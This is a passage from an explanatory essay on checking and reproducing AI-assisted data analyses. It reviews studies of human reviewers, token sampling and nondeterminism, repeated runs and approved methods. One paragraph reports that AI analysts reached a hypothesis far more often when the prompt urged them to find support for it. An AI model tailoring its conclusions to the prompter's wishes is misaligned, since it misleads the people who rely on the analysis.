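The split shows why revenue changed. If revenue rises from 5,000 to 5,500, the company might have gone from 100 projects to 110 at 50 each, or it might still have 100 projects and earn 55 on each. A manager would probably respond differently to these two cases.

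Kolli and colleagues ran ten finance questions three times each with the stronger configuration. The assistant skipped the expected breakdown in 27 of the 30 runs and used a non-standard table in 15. Both counts are based on one company's rules, so another analyst might accept some of the answers. All 30 answers looked complete and plausible, so a reader who saw only the answers would have missed the problem.

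A finance analyst who expected the breakdown would see from an operation log that it was missing. A fixed library wouldn't have prevented the omission, because it lets the model call `divide` but doesn't require it to. An approved program for the whole comparison would have included the step every time.

### Whether people catch the mistakes

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 professionals at a large software company check analyses produced by OpenAI's Code Interpreter. Participants could read the code, its comments and a plain-language explanation, and could sort and filter the data at each stage. In 41 of 52 checks, they began with the procedure. After noticing a possible problem, they often turned to the data.

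Some mistakes were visible in the data even though the procedure looked correct. One task asked for the five best-rated Nivea products, and the program selected only products whose brand was "Nivea". One participant noticed in the table that some products were listed under a separate brand, "Nivea Men". A log entry reading `brand equals: Nivea` would have looked as reasonable as the code, so a reviewer needs access to the data behind each step.

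Participants also tended to notice errors faster when the assistant had stated its assumptions. In one analysis, it wrote that it assumed the "2021" column held each hotel's rank in that year. The assumption was wrong, but because it was in writing, two participants questioned it.

*WaitGPT* comes closest to a direct comparison of operations and code. Twelve postgraduates, most of them familiar with pandas, judged whether AI-written programs were correct. For some tasks they had a diagram of the operations, and for others they had Python with a comment explaining each step. Six people saw each version of each task. These are the numbers who judged the faulty programs correctly:

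| Mistake in the program | Diagram | Commented Python |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting numbers stored as text | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Missing grouping condition | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Missing filter | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Duplicates left in, first task | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Duplicates left in, second task | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Wrong aggregation | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Total | 24 of 36 | 21 of 36 |

The diagram's small lead comes entirely from the sorting mistake, which participants found more easily because they could click through to the data. The diagram didn't help them find the missing filter. In that case, the program listed the highest-paid current employees without excluding those on leave, a mistake much like forgetting the refunds. With so few people, a difference of one is meaningless, but the results offer little support for Observable's view that visual operations are easier to follow than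 code. Ten of the 12 participants nevertheless said the diagram made them more confident that the results were correct.

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which eighteen people used an ordinary chat assistant and two versions that broke the work into parts with assumptions they could edit. Here too, participants said that both versions made checking easier, but their performance did not clearly improve. In 36 attempts with each tool, they declared a task finished with a mistake still in it 13 times with the chat, 10 times with the version organised by phases and 8 times with the one organised by steps. A difference of that size could easily be chance.

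The clearest gain comes from a 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which 15 people directed an assistant that was building prediction models. Five saw its raw record of code, tool calls and messages. Five saw layered summaries with warnings about suspicious steps. The last five used MUSE, which gave them summaries and warnings and also let them check or change a step on the spot. Each person attempted two tasks:

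| What participants saw | Successful tasks | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Raw record | 5 of 10 | 26 minutes |
| Summaries and warnings | 9 of 10 | 19 minutes |
| MUSE | 9 of 10 | 17 minutes |

The raw record contained the most detail, but people had trouble finding what mattered in it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the warnings, because the second and third groups had both. To succeed, people also had to get the assistant to fix its mistakes, which is more than a reviewer usually does.

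Participants were most willing to act on warnings about technique, such as testing a model on only one split of the data, and asked for seven revisions in response. They requested only two revisions and asked one question in response to warnings about what the data meant, although more than half of all warnings concerned unchecked assumptions about the tables. These warnings bear most directly on method choice, and acting on them takes knowledge of the business.

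### What business users notice

Business knowledge isn't always enough to find the flaws in an analysis. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in eight analyses of a television company's sales. Participants read an explanation of each method but couldn't see the code. They knew that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a bonus. They caught no flaw consistently, and every participant missed some of the serious ones.

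They were better at criticising what an analysis did than at noticing what it left out. Most didn't object when an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, though marketing staff surely know about them. A reviewer could just as easily read the shop's log without thinking of refunds.

Virk and Liu then tried numbered steps with 18 more people. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of ten people had noticed this in ordinary paragraphs, and eight of nine noticed it in the list of steps. When each step also came with two alternative methods, only four of nine did. On four other tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws, so the extra text sometimes prompted more thought and sometimes made flaws harder to notice. For most individual flaws, the steps made little difference to how many people noticed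 them.

Software can do some of the reviewer's checking. *ViseGPT* (2025) describes a tool that turns the user's request into test cases for the generated program and displays the results on a chart. Such a test could catch a missing filter if the manager asked for paid orders only, but if the manager just asked for the average sale, the tool would have no stated condition to test.

### Choosing a reviewer

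A sales manager who may be the only person who knows that refunds don't count can probably follow `filter status: paid` without training, but may not understand a page of Python. In Gu and colleagues' study, several participants who weren't fluent in Python were less confident in their checks. But one who had never used Python worked out how to do the analysis in SQL and compared those steps with the AI's explanation and comments. Knowing what a filter or a join does may therefore matter more for checking an analysis than knowing the language it's written in.

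A statistician may prefer code because it specifies the calculation exactly. WaitGPT's diagram labels some custom calculations only as a "lambda function", Python's term for a short unnamed function, so the reader has to open the code to see the formula. An operation called `mean` can also hide details, but a statistician can check the library's `mean` once and rely on it until somebody changes the library, whereas each new program needs its own check. The log must therefore record the library's version.

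People may also not read the code at all, even though Cheng's deferred review depends on a careful check before anyone shares the results. In *Vibe Coding for Visualization Implementation* (2026), people who built charts with AI rarely looked at the code, and most judged the chart by looking at it and trying it out. A chart that wrongly included refunds would pass that inspection.

None of these experiments compared how well business users find the same mistakes in a recorded operation log and in Python. The participants in *WaitGPT* were mostly comfortable with pandas and could open the code behind the diagram. Virk and Liu studied business users, but showed them steps that a model had written to describe its code and that the researchers had edited for accuracy. It is plausible that managers can audit a log better than a program, but the evidence is indirect.

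For now, it makes sense for the manager to check which orders went into the average and what counts as a sale, and for somebody who knows the software to check the joins and the treatment of blanks. Ideally, the manager would first list the expected exclusions, so that a missing one is easier to notice.

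## Whether the same question gives the same answer again

If the manager confirms that this month's average leaves out refunds, next month's should leave them out too. Whether it will depends on what the shop repeats, because people call three different things "reproducible":

| What someone repeats | Shop example |
|---|---|
| A saved analysis | Running March's program again on March's orders |
| The question | Asking the assistant for the average sale by region again |
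| The work, from its description | Giving a colleague the written method and the orders |

*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) quotes the US National Academies' definition of reproducibility, "obtaining consistent results with same data and methods". An assistant that answers the same question twice has the same data but may choose a different method the second time.

### Rerunning a saved analysis

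Saved Python and a saved operation log both give the same result again if the shop fixes four things: the data, the software versions, the order of rows and calculations, and any random seed. (The nine conditions of the replay theorem cover much the same ground.)

The order in which a program processes data can change its answer. Suppose a program keeps each customer's latest purchase, and one customer made two purchases on the same day. Without a rule for ties, the program may keep either one. Order also affects rounding. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

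A random seed is the starting value for a program's random number generator. If an analysis uses a random sample of orders, the same seed makes it pick the same sample again.

A fixed library has no inherent advantage in repeatability, since its `sort` needs a rule for ties and its `sample` needs a seed, just as Python's do. It may be easier to manage, because a developer can require these settings, while a generated script may rely on several packages whose versions someone has to record.

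Ordinary research code often gives the same answer when it is run again. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) reproduced the main results of ten published studies from their data and code, although they had chosen studies whose files made this possible. They also cite a large audit of a management journal, which reproduced the reported results of most articles when the data and code were available.

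### Asking 480 times

Asking a model to do the analysis from scratch is less reliable. Cui and Alexander tested this with 3,718 public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. The models had to combine 12 yearly files, mark the reappointments, calculate each department's yearly reappointment rate, fit a regression to test whether the rate varied with the number of appointments a department made, and draw a chart.

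Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, attempted the task with two different prompts. One prompt asked for a single script, and the other asked for five scripts in sequence. With four temperature settings and ten runs of each combination, there were 480 attempts.

| Measure | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Whether the code ran and produced the expected files | Usually higher with a single script |
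| Agreement | Whether the output exactly matched a human analyst's, after rounding | Lowest for marking reappointments and calculating rates |
| Validity | Whether the columns, data types and ranges were right | High for almost every combination |
| Consistency | How many of the ten runs matched the most common output | Not always perfect, even at temperature zero |

Valid output therefore did not guarantee agreement. A table can have the right columns and a plausible rate in every row but still count the wrong people as reappointed.

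The differences came mostly from how the programs prepared the data. How they sorted records and handled ties affected which record counted as a person's first appointment. About 1.5% of records had no organisation, and whether a program kept or dropped them changed what went into the regression. Some programs left out whole files or read the years differently.

Most runs led to the same conclusion as the human analyst's, that there was no statistically significant relationship. But the estimated slope varied in size and sign, and a few single-script runs could have led a reader to the opposite conclusion. The estimates fell into clusters, which suggests that the models used a few distinct methods.

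The study covers only one task, and its instructions deliberately left some details open, as a manager's instructions might. The models also wrote their code without seeing errors or intermediate results. To control the temperature, Cui and Alexander had to turn off GPT-5.2's reasoning and minimise Gemini Pro 3's. Current assistants that reason and check their work may vary less, but they still have to choose how to interpret an ambiguous instruction.

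### What temperature does

A model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, *z*, and software converts the scores into probabilities. The temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate:

*p<sub>i</sub>* = *e*<sup>*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *e*<sup>*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*</sup>

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-service assistant with four possible next steps, treated here as single tokens:

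| Next step | Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Pass the case to a person | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature zero, it always picks the highest-scoring token. A small difference in a data query can matter a lot. In another of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, one run filters for `status = 'active'` and another for `status IN ('active', 'pending')`.

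Temperature zero removes the deliberate randomness, but the scores can still change slightly. Thinking Machines Lab traces this mainly to servers processing several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers inside the model. A different order changes the rounding, which can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores. Every later token may then differ as well.

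The lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

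Servers also often save calculations for text they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines how reusing these calculations can change the output even when each request runs alone, without batching. Someone who uses a commercial model usually can't control the batching or the saved calculations, and the provider may also update the model.

### What a fixed library changes

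The six orders have four possible pairs of averages. A library whose `aggregate` always ignores blanks rules out the two pairs in which South is 66.67. But the model can still include or leave out the filter, so North could be 200 today and 300 tomorrow.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much a model's tool calls vary between runs when the tools themselves are deterministic. Six models had ten tools for jobs such as searching contacts, managing a calendar and doing calculations. Each model attempted each of 19 tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs in total. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sequences of tools had an average similarity of 0.87, while agreement between the arguments was 0.69. On deliberately vague requests, these figures fell to 0.79 and 0.52.

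Many differences between arguments were harmless, such as searching for "Alice" or "alice", and agreement between arguments didn't predict whether a task succeeded. In data analysis, arguments can matter more, because changing `status: paid` to `status: refunded` changes the question. The models were old (GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were among the newest) and ran at temperature 1. None of them wrote free-form code for comparison, so the study shows that variation remains with fixed tools but doesn't show how much they reduce it.

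Fixing a definition can greatly reduce variation, even when the model writes its own code. Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. One question was how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured it in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be right, because the share price rose over the decade.

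The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.69 percentage points, but at most 0.25 points among agents that used the same measure. On a vaguer question about how efficient the market was, fixing the most influential choice made little difference because many other choices remained.

The answer also depends on the model. Of 35 agents running OpenAI's Codex models, 34 counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. A company that changes its model may therefore get a different answer to the same question, even if the data and the prompt stay the same.

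### Repeating the work from its description

A colleague who repeats an analysis may have only a written account of it. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science*, automated this test in a framework known as AIRepr:

1. One model, the analyst, writes a description of its method and then the code.
2. A second model, the inspector, gets the description and basic details such as file names, but not the code.
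3. The inspector writes its own program from the description.
4. If both programs give the same result, the analysis counts as reproducible.

They tested five models, all now obsolete, on 1,032 tasks from three benchmarks. The basic prompt asked the analyst to think step by step. A second prompt also told it to make sure that someone could recreate the code from the description alone. A third method used the basic prompt but gave the analyst another attempt if the inspector's result didn't match. This is how two of the models did on DiscoveryBench, the hardest benchmark:

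| Method | GPT-4o reproducible | GPT-4o correct | o3-mini reproducible | o3-mini correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 42.7% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 31.8% |
| Instruction to be reproducible | 48.5% | 27.2% | 60.3% | 33.1% |
| Second attempt after a mismatch | 58.6% | 26.4% | 71.6% | 31.0% |

The second attempt raised reproducibility by about 16 points with each model but hardly changed accuracy. Across all the models and benchmarks, it raised reproducibility by about 12 points and accuracy by about 1.5, and the gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

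Reproducible analyses were nevertheless correct more often. With the basic prompt on DiscoveryBench, GPT-4o got 39.2% of its reproducible analyses right, compared with 22.7% of the irreproducible ones whose code ran. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 56.9% and 30.7%. o3-mini's accuracy barely differed between the two groups, but on another benchmark its irreproducible answers were more accurate.

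Zeng and colleagues conclude that reproducibility directly improves accuracy, but their results support only the weaker claim that a mismatch is a useful warning sign. Some questions are easier both to answer and to describe, which could produce much of the correlation between reproducibility and accuracy. They found a gain of about 4 points among the analyses that got a second attempt, but a second attempt might have helped even without the inspector.

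Letting the analyst work in several rounds, as most data assistants now do, sometimes made its description of the method worse, because the final version could refer back to earlier plans instead of stating the whole method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best DiscoveryBench accuracy (35.6%) when working in several rounds, but only 12.6% of its work was reproducible.

Two experienced human analysts answered 66.5% of the same tasks correctly, and the inspector could reproduce 66.5% of their work. They wrote their descriptions so that the work could be reproduced, so the inspector may have caused some of the failures. An operation log should work better than prose because it records each argument exactly, but AIRepr didn't test one.

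Newer models can follow a detailed description well. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team that had studied whether football referees show more red cards to dark-skinned players. The analysts could depart from the method where they saw a reason to, but their estimates still clustered around the human team's.

### Many runs or one approved method?

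Cui and Alexander advise running an analysis several times, with models from at least two providers, and looking at the range of results. This can reveal a choice that nobody had noticed. If seven runs put North's average at 200 and three put it at 300, the manager knows to ask what differs. But ten runs can miss such a choice. If the model includes refunds one time in ten, there is a 35% chance that all ten runs leave them out (0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35).

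Averaging the ten runs gives 230, which isn't the average sale under either definition. Some systems take a vote instead. *ReToolSQL* (2026) has a model write 16 queries, groups them by result and returns one from the largest group. It also discards empty results, so it would lose the right answer to a question such as "Which orders are missing a region?" when every order has one.

Voting relies on right answers agreeing and wrong ones differing from each other. This is reasonable when errors are random, but not when the runs share a misunderstanding. Suppose there are only two possible answers and 15 independent runs. The majority is right about 95% of the time if each run has a 70% chance of being right, but only about 5% of the time if each run has a 30% chance.

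Running an analysis many times also makes it easy to choose a convenient answer. Bertran and colleagues collected nearly 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets, and valid analyses of the same data reached opposite conclusions. The share that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the prompt strongly encouraged the model to find support than when it described the hypothesis as implausible. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs, but this didn't eliminate the effect. Anyone who relies on repeated runs should therefore report all of them, along with the prompts.

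Letting models review one another doesn't ensure that they give the same answer either. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, written reviews by AI agents left the spread of estimates almost unchanged. When the agents then saw five highly rated reports, 87% of those measuring volume in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those counting shares switched to dollars.

Gao and Xiao instead propose listing the choices once. One model lists them, another rejects the invalid options, and software runs a selection of the valid combinations. This cost a median of $56 per published study, compared with $1,558 for the experiment with 150 agents. For the six orders, the list has two choices and four combinations, and a manager could go through it in a minute.

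When a research question has several defensible methods, the range of results is part of the answer, and reporting only the result of one approved method would mislead readers. A monthly sales figure is different because the shop can decide how to define it. A few varied runs beforehand may help the shop find the choices it needs to make. After that, it makes more sense to approve one method and store the program than to let a model choose again every month.

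### Repeatable and wrong

Approval also preserves any mistake that the reviewer missed. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) asked three models to pick the top 20 genes from a table of borderline statistical results. Each model repeated its own list in all ten runs. Gemini 3's list matched the reference exactly, GPT-5.2's overlapped with it only slightly, and Claude Opus 4.5's shared no genes with it. A user could not have told from the repeated answers alone which model was right. The models read the table directly, so running code might have prevented some of these errors.

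If the shop's approved program lacks the filter for paid orders, replaying a perfect operation log will only give 300 for North again.

Finding the error requires checking the program's work against an outside source. For example, if the accounts show 400 in paid northern orders but the orders used to calculate the average add up to 900, the program may be missing a filter. Someone can then use the saved logs to identify which past reports need correcting.
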